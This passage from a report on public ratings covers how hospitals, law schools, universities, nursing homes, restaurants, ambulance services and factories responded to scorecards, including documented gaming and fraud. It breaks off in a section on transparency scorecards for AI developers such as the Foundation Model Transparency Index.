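The researchers examined 2,234 hospital stays among people insured through the Alliance's members and found no shift away from poorly rated hospitals or towards highly rated ones. Switching may have been unusually hard there, because more than 85 per cent of doctors in the area belonged to groups tied to one hospital. Reputation seems to have motivated the hospitals more than lost business did.

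### Results elsewhere

Wisconsin's hospitals may have responded more than most. Mehrotra, Bodenheimer and Dudley (2003), in *Employers' efforts to measure and improve hospital quality*, interviewed employers and hospitals in eleven American communities where employers had produced report cards. Some report cards led to improvement, but others had less effect because employers and hospitals argued over goals, methods and whether to publish.

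Publishing ratings seems to prompt hospitals to work on quality. Nearly a dozen studies have found this effect fairly consistently, according to The Hospitalist, a magazine for hospital doctors. Under later public reporting on groups of doctors in Wisconsin, performance improved in many areas, including cholesterol control and breast cancer screening, according to the Commonwealth Fund's *Publicly Reported Quality-of-Care Measures Influenced Wisconsin*. The groups said they could act on only some of the measures and had to set priorities, much as the multitask model would predict.

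Evidence that report cards help patients live longer or recover better is much weaker. In the mid-2000s the US government began publishing figures for hospitals across the country on a website, Hospital Compare. Many of its early indicators measured process, such as whether heart attack patients received aspirin on arrival. Researchers have found little evidence that Hospital Compare, or hospital report cards in general, had a significant effect on patients' outcomes.

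## University rankings, nursing-home stars and self-reported data

New York's hospitals could record their patients as sicker than they were, but they could hardly hide a death. Other raters rely on unaudited figures from the organisations they rate. *U.S. News & World Report*, an American magazine, has long ranked universities, law schools and business schools partly on such figures. The US government's star ratings of nursing homes combine the homes' own reports with inspectors' findings, so researchers can check one against the other.

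### How U.S. News ranked law schools

In the 2010s, U.S. News based 40 per cent of a law school's score on surveys that asked academics, lawyers and judges to rate schools from one to five. The schools supplied the data for the rest: their students' admission scores and grades, their spending, and how many graduates had jobs or had passed the bar exam required to practise law. The American Bar Association, which accredits law schools, also published most of these figures, but not the spending.

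| Part of the score | Typical weight in the 2010s | Weight from 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Reputation among legal academics | 25% | 12.5% |
| Reputation among lawyers and judges | 15% | 12.5% |
| Test scores, grades and acceptance rate | 25% | 10% |
| Graduate employment | 18% | 33% |
| Bar exam results | 2% | 25% |
| Spending per student | 11.25% | None |
| Student-faculty ratio and library | 3.75% | 7% |

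For test scores, U.S. News used the median, the score of the student in the middle of the class. Suppose a class of nine has scores of 155, 156, 158, 159, 160, 162, 163, 165 and 166 on the law school admission test. The median is 160. If the school replaces the student who scored 159 with one who scored 162, the median rises to 162, though the average rises by only a third of a point. A scholarship that attracts that one applicant is therefore worth a lot to the school. The school could also replace its three lowest scorers with much weaker applicants and keep the same median.

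### What the ranking did to law schools

In *Rankings and Reactivity* (2007) and a book, *Engines of Anxiety* (2016), the sociologists Wendy Espeland and Michael Sauder describe how schools reacted to the ranking. The book draws on more than 200 interviews with deans, other administrators and students. Espeland and Sauder identify two mechanisms by which the ranking changed schools.

Rankings can become self-fulfilling prophecies, beliefs that come true because people act on them. Few survey respondents know much about most of the nearly 200 schools they could rate, so they may fall back on last year's ranking. Applicants use it too. Suppose two equally good schools come 40th and 55th by luck. Applicants with high scores choose the first, its median score rises, and the next year it deserves its higher place by the ranking's own standards. The gap between the schools then lasts, when it would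 normally fade through regression to the mean. Sauder and Lancaster (2006) found in *Do Rankings Matter?* that a school's rank affected how many people applied and how strong they were.

The other mechanism is commensuration, which means turning unlike things into amounts on a single scale. A ranking may place a law school that trains public defenders for rural counties above or below one that trains lawyers for Wall Street. Readers can compare the schools at a glance, but they can easily overlook whatever the formula leaves out. Ranks also exaggerate small differences. Many schools in the middle of the list have nearly the same total score, so a fraction of a point can separate them by several places.

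Espeland and Sauder group the effects into three kinds. Schools moved resources, for example by shifting scholarships from students who needed money to students with high test scores, and by sending glossy brochures to the people who filled in the reputation survey. They redefined work, so that careers staff spent time tracking down graduates to ask whether they had jobs and had less time to help students find them. They also gamed the ranking, in some cases by moving applicants with low scores into part-time programmes, which U.S. News did not count until 2009. Some schools hired their own unemployed graduates for short-term jobs that covered the date on which schools counted who was working.

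Schools could inflate the spending they reported. In *The $8.78 Million Maneuver* (2005), Alex Wellen reported in the *New York Times* that the University of Illinois law school had counted the $8.78 million market value of online legal research services as spending, though it paid only a small fraction of that.

Scholarships for high scorers are harder to classify as improvement or gaming. A school that attracts stronger students may well teach better classes. But these students would have gone to law school anyway, so the scholarships mostly move them from one school to another, much as a surgeon who avoids very ill patients leaves them to other surgeons. If every school offers such scholarships, the profession gets the same students, and those who need financial help get less of it.

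Interviews can't show how large these effects were. U.S. News ranked practically every accredited law school, so there was no unranked group for comparison, and deans may have blamed the ranking for decisions they would have made anyway. The gaming is easier to attribute to the ranking, because a school has little other reason to time a six-week job so that it includes the day employment is counted.

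### Why schools could not ignore it

Many deans thought the ranking was nonsense but still worked to climb it. If all of them had ignored it, none would have lost much, but a dean who was the only one to ignore it could expect to lose applicants and hear complaints from alumni and donors.

U.S. News ranks colleges even if they don't submit their own figures, its data chief Robert Morse explained, according to TaxProf Blog's *Columbia's U.S. News Ranking Plummets From 2 to 18* (2022). Reed College in Oregon had refused to submit data for nearly 30 years and still appeared in the rankings.

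In *Strength in Numbers?* (2006), Sauder and Espeland argued that law schools were under unusual pressure because a single ranking dominated. Business schools had several rankings, so a dean whose school did badly in one could point to a better result in another. Disagreement among raters may have this advantage, but it can also weaken a company's reasons to improve.

### The law schools withdraw

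On 16 November 2022 Yale Law School, which U.S. News had ranked first every year since 1990, announced it would stop supplying data for the ranking. Harvard followed the same day, and more than 40 schools had joined them by early 2023. Yale's dean, Heather Gerken, argued that the ranking discouraged schools from supporting public-interest careers and giving need-based aid.

One of her complaints was about a rule meant to prevent gaming. After schools began hiring their own graduates, U.S. News gave less credit for jobs that a school paid for. This also reduced the credit for Yale graduates who worked for charities and public agencies on fellowships funded by Yale, so the formula treated careers in public service much like short-term jobs in a school's own offices.

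In January 2023 U.S. News announced a new method based on its surveys and on data published by the American Bar Association, so it no longer needed the schools' cooperation. It stopped counting schools' spending, roughly halved the weight of legal academics' opinions, and more than halved the weight of admission scores. School-funded jobs now got full credit if they were full-time and long-term and used the graduate's legal training. A school could still raise its employment figure by funding jobs, but it would have to pay for about a year of legal work, which would be of some benefit to the graduate.

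The boycott changed the formula but removed no school from the list. Yale and Stanford, which had also withdrawn, shared first place in 2023, 2024 and 2025. They risked the least by withdrawing, since their reputations don't depend on U.S. News.

The new weights also created new incentives, because employment and bar results together went from 20 to 58 per cent of the score. These outcomes matter to students, but a school can raise its bar pass rate by dismissing students who seem likely to fail as well as by teaching better.

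### Temple University's business school

From at least 2010 to 2018, Moshe Porat, dean of Temple University's Fox School of Business in Philadelphia, had subordinates send false information to U.S. News and other publications, according to the Department of Justice's *United States v. Moshe Porat, et al.* The existence of several business school rankings did not prevent the fraud.

The scheme grew out of ordinary planning. According to Judge Chung's appeal court opinion in *United States v. Moshe Porat* (2023), Porat first set up a committee to study the rankings and find ways to rise in them. He later disbanded it and had one employee, who reported directly to him, complete the surveys. By 2014 he, that employee and a professor had worked out how the U.S. News formula operated and were falsifying the data that went into it.

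They reported that every student in the online MBA programme had taken the GMAT, the standard business school admission test, when far fewer had. They also misreported grades, student debt and offers of admission. For the part-time MBA, they mixed in figures from other programmes, including an executive programme, which made the part-time students look more experienced than they were.

| Fox School programme | Rank in 2014 | Highest rank | Rank once U.S. News resumed | Students, 2014–15 | Students, 2017–18 | Students, 2019–20 |
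|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Online MBA | 9 | 1 (2015–2018) | 41 | 133 | 336 | 106 |
| Part-time MBA | 53 | 7 (2017) | 41 | 88 | 194 | 117 |

The government estimated that the additional students brought in almost $40 million in tuition. It attributed all of the growth to the ranking, although some of those students might have come anyway. But two former students testified that they had chosen Fox because it ranked first, and enrolment collapsed after the false data became public, though the scandal itself must have put some people off. The professor had told Porat in January 2015 that the school could lose more than 100 students if it fell in the ranking, so a school that has attracted students with false data risks losing enrolment if it starts reporting accurately.

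On 9 January 2018 an article about Fox's fourth consecutive first place mentioned that all of its students had taken the GMAT. Other administrators at the school knew this was false. They warned Porat not to hold a champagne toast to the ranking, but he held it anyway. The next day they decided to tell U.S. News, which had not discovered the fraud itself. Two weeks later U.S. News removed the online programme's rank.

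A jury convicted Porat of wire fraud and conspiracy in November 2021. In March 2022 a judge sentenced him to 14 months in prison and a $250,000 fine, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office's *Former Temple Business School Dean Sentenced to Over One Year in Prison*.

Porat argued on appeal that the students had lost nothing, because they had paid for an education and received one. The court disagreed, holding that a jury could reasonably find that students were also paying for the value of a highly ranked degree, which Porat had compared to a rising share price. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in June 2025, as The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Supreme Court won’t review the fraud conviction of former dean of Temple* (2025) reported. Porat, who has served his sentence, still says he is innocent and blames a subordinate.

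### Columbia University

Columbia rose to second place in the U.S. News ranking of national universities in September 2021, tied with Harvard and MIT. Michael Thaddeus, a mathematics professor at Columbia, doubted the figures behind this rise and compared them with public sources, such as the university's class listings and its reports to the US Department of Education. He published the results as *An Investigation of the Facts Behind Columbia’s U.S. News Ranking* (2022).

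Columbia had told U.S. News that 96.5 per cent of its non-medical faculty worked full-time, but its reports to the government implied about 74 per cent, according to the summary of the *Investigation*. It claimed a student-faculty ratio of six to one, but Thaddeus calculated between eight and eleven to one using the method U.S. News prescribed. It also claimed that 82.5 per cent of its undergraduate classes had fewer than 20 students, while he estimated between 63 and 67 per cent from the listings.

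Columbia at first defended its No. 2 rank (Byrne, 2022, *Columbia Claims It Deserves Its No. 2 Rank*). It then began a review and decided not to submit data that summer because, according to *Provost Mary Boyce's Statement Regarding U.S. News and World Report's Undergraduate Survey*, it could not finish the review properly by the July deadline.

In September 2022 Columbia conceded that it had used "outdated and/or incorrect methodologies" for class sizes and for the share of faculty with the highest degree in their field (I Love the Upper West Side, *Following Controversy, Columbia Drops to No. 18 on U.S. News List*). Its corrected figures put about 57 per cent of classes under 20 students, lower than Thaddeus had estimated. The university did not concede his other points, and nobody has shown that it set out to deceive. It stopped taking part in the undergraduate ranking in 2023, and in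 2025 it agreed to pay $9 million to settle a lawsuit by former students, without admitting wrongdoing.

U.S. News ranked Columbia 18th that September, down 16 places. Because it had no new submission from the university, it used other sources and its own estimates, so the drop doesn't measure how much the wrong data had helped. Thaddeus thought the new rank was as meaningless as the old one. He called it "ridiculous" to conclude that Columbia was now worse than Cornell but better than Berkeley, according to Fortune's *Columbia University ranking scandal raises questions* (2022).

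The false figures at both universities were discovered because they were public and an insider recognised that they couldn't be right. U.S. News doesn't disclose how much universities claim to spend on instruction, so outsiders can't check those figures in the same way.

### How nursing homes earn their stars

The Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services (CMS), the agency that runs the main US public health insurance programmes, has given nursing homes star ratings since 2008. The overall rating starts from the findings of outside inspectors. CMS then adjusts it using two other ratings, for staffing and for quality measures such as how many residents fall or have bedsores. In the system's early years, the homes themselves reported the data for both.

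*Five-star ratings for sub-par service* (Han, Yaraghi and Gopal, 2016) describes how self-reported data adjust a nursing home's inspection rating. In outline, a home gains a star for each self-reported area rated excellent and loses one for each rated one star. A home with three stars from its inspection can therefore end up with anywhere from one to five, while a home with one star can reach only two.

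In April 2009, one nursing home in the paper had three stars for inspection but only one each for staffing and quality measures, so its overall rating was one star. By July its overall rating was four stars. One of the three extra stars came from a better inspection, and the other two came from its self-reported staffing and quality measures, which had each risen from one star to two.

Nursing homes with higher ratings were more profitable. Homes with three stars overall made an average profit of $10.44 per patient per day, and those with five stars made $16.88. For a home with 100 patients, the difference is about $235,000 a year. Five-star homes may also be more profitable for other reasons, such as having richer residents.

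Between 2009 and 2013, the share of nursing homes with four or five stars for quality measures rose from about 40 to 60 per cent, while the distribution of inspection stars did not change. This contrast doesn't by itself show gaming, because CMS awards inspection stars on a curve. Roughly the same share of homes in each state gets each rating, so the distribution would have stayed the same even if every home had improved.

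### Testing the self-reports

Han and colleagues looked for better evidence in the records of 1,219 Californian nursing homes. They reasoned that if the self-reports were honest, homes that reported good care should also have done well in inspections. The correlation between self-reports and inspection results was only about 0.2 in the same year, and slightly negative with the next year's inspection. This is weak evidence of cheating, because staffing, bedsores and the faults an inspector notices are different things, and one inspection is a noisy measure.

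Complaints to the state health department gave them another test. The table shows the average number of complaints per home:

| Stars from inspection | Overall 1 | Overall 2 | Overall 3 | Overall 4 | Overall 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8.0 | 7.0 | – | – | – |
| 2 | 6.2 | 6.3 | 6.0 | 8.4 | – |
| 3 | 3.9 | 3.9 | 4.6 | 4.9 | 4.1 |
| 4 | – | 3.9 | 3.8 | 3.5 | 2.8 |
| 5 | – | – | 6.7 | 2.2 | 2.4 |

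The stars that homes gained beyond their inspection rating were almost unrelated to complaints. Homes with four stars overall had between 2.2 and 8.4 complaints, depending on their inspection rating. Among homes with three stars from inspection, those that had risen to five overall had about as many complaints as those that had fallen to one.

Homes that rose from four stars to five are an exception. They had significantly fewer complaints than other homes with four inspection stars, so at least some of them may have deserved the fifth star. The test is also biased towards inspections. Some of the same complaints had already counted towards CMS's ratings, so complaints would correlate more closely with inspection stars than with self-reports even if every home were honest.

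To estimate how many homes had inflated their ratings, the researchers picked out 1,345 yearly records that looked honest, because the self-reports hadn't raised the overall rating and the home had few complaints. From these they predicted the highest rating a home could plausibly earn given its size, ownership and other characteristics. Of the other 3,033 records, 6 per cent exceeded that maximum under a strict test and 12.5 per cent under a looser one. The published version, Han, Yaraghi and Gopal (2018), *Winning at All Costs*, put the share of inflating homes between 6 and 8.5 per cent, according to HealthExec's *How nursing homes may be gaming Medicare star ratings*.

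These percentages are rough, because an outstanding home would be counted as an inflator if it did better than its size and ownership predicted, and a mediocre home that exaggerated a little would be missed. Large homes and for-profit homes were more likely to be counted as inflators. The finding on size may be partly an artefact, because large homes tend to attract more complaints and so were less likely to be in the honest group.

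### What payroll records revealed

Payroll records gave a more direct check on staffing. Under the old system, a home reported its staffing for the two weeks before its annual inspection. Suppose managers expect the inspector and put ten nurses on duty each day during those two weeks, but eight during the rest of the year. The home reports ten, although its average for the year is about 8.1. The reported figure is accurate for those two weeks, but this is a form of boundary shifting.

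From mid-2016 CMS required homes to submit payroll-based records for every day of the year, and in April 2018 it began using them for the staffing stars. In *Most Nursing Homes Overstated Staffing for Years* (2018), Jordan Rau compared these records with the homes' earlier self-reports for the *New York Times* and Kaiser Health News. Seven in ten homes had lower staffing under the new method, and the average fall was 12 per cent. Weekends had about 11 per cent fewer nurses and 8 per cent fewer aides than weekdays, a gap that a two-week average could not show.

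The 12 per cent includes both false reports and honest reports of an unrepresentative fortnight, and the comparison can't separate them. Both kinds misled families by making a home look better than it usually was. Some of the 12 per cent also comes from different definitions, since the payroll system deducts meal breaks and leaves out unpaid overtime.

In July 2018 CMS gave nearly 1,400 nursing homes its lowest staffing rating because they had too many days without a registered nurse or had not supplied adequate payroll data. In 2022 it added weekend staffing and staff turnover to the rating. Homes now have fewer ways to raise their staffing scores without employing more people and keeping them.

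The Gabelli School of Business, where Han works, credits his research with prompting CMS to make self-reported data more accurate (*Xu Han, PhD, Assistant Professor of Information, Technology, and Operations*). His research can't have prompted the switch to payroll records, because the 2016 paper describes that change as already under way.

Many of the quality measures still depended on data that the nursing homes reported themselves. Sanghavi, Pan and Caudry (2020) checked homes' reports of falls against Medicare claims for hospital treatment. The homes had reported only about 58 per cent of the falls that caused a major injury and sent a resident to hospital. A home that reported few falls could therefore have had few falls or failed to report them.

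Antipsychotic drugs present a similar problem. Homes sometimes use them to sedate residents with dementia, which can be dangerous, so CMS counts how many residents receive them, excluding those with schizophrenia, for whom the drugs are a standard treatment. A home can therefore lower its figure by recording a diagnosis of schizophrenia without stopping the drug. In 2023 CMS began auditing these diagnoses and lowering the ratings of homes that couldn't support them. In 2025 it announced that it would also count prescriptions from insurance claims, so that homes could no longer improve their figures by failing to report a drug.

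## When ratings bring real improvement

Nursing homes could inflate their star ratings because they supplied much of the data themselves. Restaurants have less opportunity to inflate their hygiene grades because an official inspects the kitchen without warning. Customers can see the grade in the window before they decide where to eat.

### Hygiene grades in Los Angeles

In November 1997 a Los Angeles television station broadcast hidden-camera footage of dirty restaurant kitchens. A month later the county voted to make restaurants display their inspection results, and in January 1998 inspectors began issuing grade cards. A restaurant starts each inspection with 100 points and loses some for each violation, such as five for food at the wrong temperature or three for signs of cockroaches. A score of 90 or more earns an A, 80 to 89 a B and 70 to 79 a C. A restaurant that scores below 70 gets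 a card with its score instead of a letter.

In *The Effect of Information on Product Quality* (2003), Jin and Leslie followed more than 13,000 restaurants from 1996 to 1998. The average inspection score rose from about 75 to about 90, but roughly ten of those points came from two changes in how inspectors scored. Jin and Leslie attributed a further 4.4 points, a rise of 5.3 per cent, to compulsory grade cards.

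Customers responded too. Before the cards, a restaurant's revenue did not change with its hygiene score. Afterwards, restaurants with an A took in 5.7 per cent more than before, those with a B 0.7 per cent more, and those with a C 1 per cent less. For an average restaurant, the gain from an A was nearly $15,000 a year.

The revenue finding is more reliable than the one about scores. Inspectors visited restaurants at random times, so for several months Jin and Leslie could compare restaurants that had a card with those that didn't yet have one. They had no such comparison for scores, because every inspection after January 1998 produced a card. The television report could have prompted some owners to clean up even without the cards.

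### Scores just above the boundary

Before the cards, the distribution of scores was smooth. Afterwards it had a large spike at exactly 90, the lowest score that earns an A, and a smaller one at 80. Some owners may have aimed for just 90. Jin and Leslie thought it more likely that inspectors were ignoring a violation when a restaurant was a point or two short of an A. This raises the score without making the kitchen cleaner, so it has the same effect as gaming, even though the inspector works for the rater.

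The share of restaurants with an A rose from 58 per cent at the start of the programme to 83 per cent by 2003, according to the Transparency Policy Project, a research group. The grades alone can't show how many of these restaurants had become cleaner. Jin and Leslie therefore looked at faults in the building, such as poor ventilation or damaged walls. Inspectors find these harder to ignore, because the next inspector may ask why a colleague missed an obviously old fault. Restaurants lost about 19 per cent fewer points for such faults once they had to post their grades, which suggests that some owners paid for repairs.

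### The disputed fall in food poisoning

Jin and Leslie's most striking evidence was their estimate that the cards reduced hospital admissions for food poisoning by about 20 per cent, a drop that lenient inspectors could not have caused. Nearly 30 jurisdictions worldwide have adopted restaurant grading since the study appeared. In *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*, Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader (2019) found that officials and commentators cited the illness finding in 61 per cent of the debates they identified.

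Ho and colleagues re-examined the finding with hospital records from 1983 to 2009 and the illness reports that Californian doctors and laboratories must file. They found that one of the largest salmonella outbreaks in the state's history had hit Southern California a few years before the cards. Its main source appears to have been a single egg ranch. Egg producers responded with testing and vaccination, and cases fell across the region. Neighbouring Orange County did not grade its restaurants, but its salmonella rate fell as much as that of Los Angeles:

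| Reported salmonella cases per 100,000 people | 1994 | 1997 | 1998 | 1999 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles County | 25.2 | 20.0 | 16.1 | 11.8 |
| Orange County | 24.8 | 20.3 | 12.0 | 11.0 |

The original study's hospital data began in 1995, after the outbreak had peaked, and it compared Los Angeles with the rest of California, including the north, which the outbreak had not reached. Its estimate therefore counted the end of the outbreak as an effect of the cards. When Ho and colleagues applied the same method to the other Southern Californian counties, they found an equally large apparent effect, although none of those counties had changed its grading policy at the time.

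Jin and Leslie also used digestive illnesses that don't come from food, such as ulcers, as a comparison, but they wrongly assumed that admissions for these illnesses and for food poisoning followed the same trend outside Los Angeles. After January 1998, food poisoning admissions were about 17 per cent lower than in the previous three years, both in Los Angeles and in the rest of Southern California, while admissions for the other illnesses were 8 or 9 per cent higher in both places. Averaging the two trends outside Los Angeles gives a fall of about 5 per cent. Against that average, food poisoning in Los Angeles seems to have fallen unusually fast and the other illnesses to have risen unusually fast, so the model produces an estimate that the cards reduced food poisoning by about a quarter. The effect disappears when the model includes a separate trend for each kind of illness.

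Jin and Leslie (2019) replied that Los Angeles still did better than central and northern California, though not significantly better than the rest of Southern California. They suggested that the cards might have improved hygiene in neighbouring counties too. Handan-Nader and Ho (2019), in *Did Restaurant Hygiene Grading in Los Angeles Immediately Reduce Foodborne Illness*, think this is unlikely because Southern California covers more than 55,000 square miles and the decline began in 1994, over three years before the cards. If the cards had caused the decline, it should have appeared in Los Angeles first and spread gradually. Both sides now agree that the model with separate trends is more trustworthy.

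The cards may still have affected health. Los Angeles had only about 213 hospital admissions a year for salmonella, and a single outbreak can change the total a lot. The corrected estimate for 1995 to 1999 is zero, but its margin of error runs from a fall of almost a fifth to a rise of just over a fifth. In an earlier version of their study, Ho and colleagues noted that the sounder methods could miss even a substantial effect.

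They did not re-examine the findings on scores and revenue, so it still seems that customers rewarded good grades and restaurants made some repairs. Nobody knows whether fewer people fell ill.

### The action cycle

In *The Effectiveness of Regulatory Disclosure Policies* (2006), Weil, Fung, Graham and Fagotto use an "action cycle" to describe how public information changes companies. Users first have to notice the information, understand it and act on it, for example by buying elsewhere. The company then has to notice the change in their behavior, work out the reason for it, and decide that it is worth responding. The cycle can fail at any step. It is more likely to work when the information reaches people as part of a decision they already make.

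Los Angeles's restaurant grade cards were a leading example in this research. Customers see the card just before choosing a restaurant and can easily walk to another. The owner soon notices any lost revenue.

*Digitizing Disclosure*, a later study conducted with the city of San Francisco and the review site Yelp, suggests that presentation matters. It found that showing hygiene scores on Yelp reduced purchase intentions by 12 per cent for restaurants with low scores, relative to the others. Adding a prominent alert for the same low-scoring restaurants reduced purchase intentions by a further 9 per cent. The alert also made a restaurant less likely to receive a second one. It made existing results easier to notice and required no extra inspections.

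Hygiene suits this kind of grading because nearly everyone wants more of it. According to the Stanford Graduate School of Business (2005), Leslie doubted that report cards for American health insurers would work as well. Some people want the cheapest plan and others the best care at any price, so the same grade would mean different things to them. Insurers might also change their plans to meet criteria that were wrong for them.

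The action cycle fits hospital report cards less well, because Wisconsin's hospitals responded to a public report even though patients did not leave the poorly rated ones.

### Ambulance targets in England and Wales

People who call an ambulance can't choose which service sends it, so ambulance services face no pressure from customers. The UK's health services set them all the same target, which was to arrive within eight minutes at 75 per cent of the most serious emergencies, where the patient's life might be in immediate danger. Officials thought meeting the target could save up to 1,800 people under 75 a year from fatal heart attacks.

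England and Wales were both supposed to meet the target in 2001, but they enforced it differently. England included it in its annual star ratings, which gave each health service organisation, or trust, between zero and three stars. An ambulance trust that reached fewer than 65 per cent of the most serious calls in time got zero stars. In Wales the government published results but did not rank services or punish them for missing the target.

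Star ratings mattered a great deal to staff at English hospital trusts. When the government first rated hospitals in 2001, twelve got zero stars, and six of their chief executives lost their jobs. Nurses at one zero-star hospital asked for changing rooms because people accosted them in the street when they wore their uniforms.

Ratings for ambulance trusts began in 2002. Bevan and Hamblin (2009) compared the results in *Hitting and missing targets by ambulance services for emergency calls*. The table shows how many of England's 31 ambulance trusts (32 in the first year) met each standard.

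| Standard | 2000–01 | 2001–02 | 2002–03 | 2003–04 | 2004–05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75% of the most serious calls within 8 minutes | 3 | 13 | 17 | 22 | 26 |
| 95% of other emergency calls within 14 minutes (urban) or 19 minutes (rural) | 13 | 18 | 13 | 11 | 7 |
| 75% of other emergency calls within 8 minutes | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

A trust could lose all its stars for missing the eight-minute target for the most serious calls, and performance against that target improved dramatically. The standard in the second row counted for much less until late 2004, and the one in the third row was never part of the ratings. Neither showed lasting improvement. The multitask model predicts this pattern, although the table can't show whether trusts took ambulances away from other patients or just didn't try harder for them.

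Wales missed the target so badly that its service would have counted as failing in England. Its government responded by lowering the target to 65 per cent in 2004 and 60 per cent in 2005. The two countries classified calls slightly differently, but Welsh auditors found that using the English categories would have put only 0.6 per cent more calls in the most serious group.

This comparison is good evidence that a target works better when public ratings and penalties back it. As Bevan and Hamblin acknowledge, it can't separate the effect of public shame from the effect of managers' fear for their jobs. It also covers only two countries, so other differences between them may have mattered.

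Bevan and Hamblin think reputation was an important part of the pressure. They draw on an earlier argument by Hibbard and colleagues, who ran the Wisconsin study, that a performance measure has an effect only if it ranks organisations, reaches a wide audience, is easy for the public to understand, and is followed by reports that show who has improved. England's star ratings met all four conditions. Scotland's reports on hospital outcomes, which began in 1984, deliberately avoided ranking hospitals and got little publicity, and hospital staff rarely used them.

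### Altered response times

Some of England's improvement was not real. In *What's Measured Is What Matters* (2006), Bevan and Hood reported that about a third of ambulance trusts had "corrected" response times to bring them under eight minutes.

A trust that reached 72 per cent of the most serious calls in time could meet the target by changing the recorded times of three in every 100 of those calls.

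Altered times are unlikely to explain the whole improvement. The lowest result among English trusts rose from 42 per cent in 2000–01 to 68 per cent in 2004–05. To produce a rise that large by altering times alone, a trust would have had to change about one record in four. But it could also have reclassified slow calls as less serious, so the size of the real improvement remains uncertain.

English ambulance services were still close to the target several years after the star ratings ended. In 2009–10 they reached 74.3 per cent of the most serious calls in time, according to the National Audit Office's *Transforming NHS ambulance services* (2011). By then the health service had standardised how it timed responses, which gave services less freedom to decide when to start the clock.

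But the new timing system and the target together led services to send more than one vehicle to the same call and then stand down the ones they didn't need. A second vehicle may reach some patients sooner, but it is then unavailable to other callers. The National Audit Office also found that services were applying the target to a much wider group of patients than the seriously ill people it was meant for.

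From April 2011 the target became one of a range of indicators that gave more weight to what happened to patients. The National Audit Office welcomed the change but pointed out that ambulance services would need hospitals' help to measure outcomes accurately. Public Finance's *Flawed targets and the ambulance service* describes a later reform that gave call handlers more time to assess calls that were unlikely to be life-threatening. The reform also introduced a target for how soon stroke patients receive a brain scan or treatment after the emergency call. This target covers the hospital's work as well as the ambulance's, so a service can't meet it just by getting a vehicle to the patient.

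Bevan and Hamblin don't think gaming is a reason to give up on ratings. They argue that people are unlikely to take a measure seriously if it gives them no incentive to game it. Anyone designing a rating to put pressure on organisations should therefore plan from the start how to detect and prevent gaming.

### Factories graded by colour

Governments have also used public grades to put pressure on polluters. In 1995 Indonesia's environmental agency began grading factories' water pollution under a programme called PROPER. Gold and green are for factories that do better than the law requires, blue is for those that comply, and red and black are for those that don't, with black the worst. At first the agency named only the best factories. It gave the others about six months to clean up and avoid public shame before it published their grades.

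In *Public Disclosure of Industrial Pollution* (2007), García, Sterner and Afsah estimated that the programme reduced two standard measures of organic water pollution by about 32 per cent. Factories with poor records responded most. This resembles the finding about companies with bad KLD grades, and regression to the mean could partly explain both.

In 2017, the Indian state of Maharashtra introduced a similar scheme, which gives factories one to five stars based on the amount of fine particles in their chimney smoke. Stars and colours are easy for people living near a factory to understand, but they hide differences within a grade. A factory that has just reached the next grade therefore gains little from cutting its emissions further, much like a restaurant with a score of 90.

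### Six conditions for improvement

The table lists six conditions that should make improvement more likely. "Comparison" means researchers compared similar cases that differed in the condition. "Plausible" means the condition makes sense and fits the cases, but no such comparison shows it leads to more improvement.

| Condition | Evidence from the cases | Support |
|---|---|---|
| Someone other than the rated organisation measures performance | Most nursing homes' staffing figures fell when payroll records replaced their own estimates. Restaurant inspectors were independent but seem to have been lenient near a grade boundary. | Comparison for more accurate scores; plausible for improvement |
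| The indicator is closely linked to the outcome people care about | Restaurant scores rose, but researchers could not show that illness fell. At Sustainalytics, score gains that followed changes in the weights did not predict fewer damaging news reports. | Plausible |
| Someone with influence acts on the score | English ambulance trusts improved under star ratings, while Wales missed the same target without them. Customers need not be the ones who act. | Comparison |
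| The organisation can afford to improve | Companies with poor KLD grades cut emissions more when they had cheap ways to do so, though chance may explain part of this. | Comparison, but weak |
| Gaming is difficult or costly | At Continental, the suspicious speed-up near the 15-minute limit was larger on planes whose arrival times staff recorded by hand. | Comparison for less gaming; plausible for improvement |
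| The rater revises its method when organisations game it | England changed its ambulance targets, and the US government began auditing nursing homes' schizophrenia diagnoses. Neither had a similar rater with an unchanged method for comparison. | Plausible |

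## How AI developers have responded to scorecards

Most of what outsiders know about an AI developer's safety practices comes from documents the developer chose to publish, and the people who rate AI companies work largely from those documents. AI developers don't face an equivalent of the unannounced inspections that restaurants do.

Two scorecards of AI developers have run for several editions. Academics at Stanford and other universities began the Foundation Model Transparency Index (FMTI) in October 2023 to score how much developers disclose. Since December 2024, the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, has published the AI Safety Index, which grades how safely developers work.

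### A hundred questions about disclosure

A foundation model is a large AI model, such as OpenAI's GPT-4, trained on a huge amount of data and used in many products. The Foundation Model Transparency Index (FMTI) has 100 yes-or-no indicators about a company's flagship model, each worth one point. Some concern what went into the model, such as training data and computing power. Others concern the model itself, including which risks the company tested for, and the rest concern who uses the model and under what rules. Two researchers score every indicator separately and discuss any disagreements, and companies can contest their draft scores before publication.

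The indicators reward disclosure, not good conduct. A company that discloses a large carbon footprint gets the same point as one that discloses a small one. Because the index is meant to measure transparency, a company improves whenever it discloses useful information it used to keep private, even if it changes nothing else.

The average score went up sharply in the second edition and down sharply in the third, but the researchers also changed how they did the scoring:

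| | October 2023 | May 2024 | December 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average score | 37 | 58 | 40.7 |
| Companies rated | 10 | 14 | 13 |
| Companies that wrote their own report | 0 | 14 | 7 |
| Indicators unchanged from the previous edition | – | 100 | 9 |

### The rise in 2024

For the first edition of the Foundation Model Transparency Index, the researchers searched the internet for what ten companies had already published. For the second, they kept the same indicators but asked companies to write a report addressing each one. Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues (2024), in *The Foundation Model Transparency Index v1.1*, explain that this spared them the search and the worry that they had missed something. It also gave companies a chance to disclose facts they had never published.

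Companies disclosed new information on an average of 16.6 of the 100 indicators, and Bommasani and colleagues attribute much of the 21-point rise in the average score to this. Some of the rest may come from information that was already public but that the researchers had not found in 2023. Changes in which companies were rated explain little of the rise, because the eight companies in both editions gained 19 points on average.

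Some of the new disclosures required almost no sacrifice from the companies. Several companies said for the first time that they did not use human workers to create training data. Other disclosures revealed more, such as how much computing power a company had used to train its flagship model. Companies remained secretive about the copyright status of their data and their models' effects on society.

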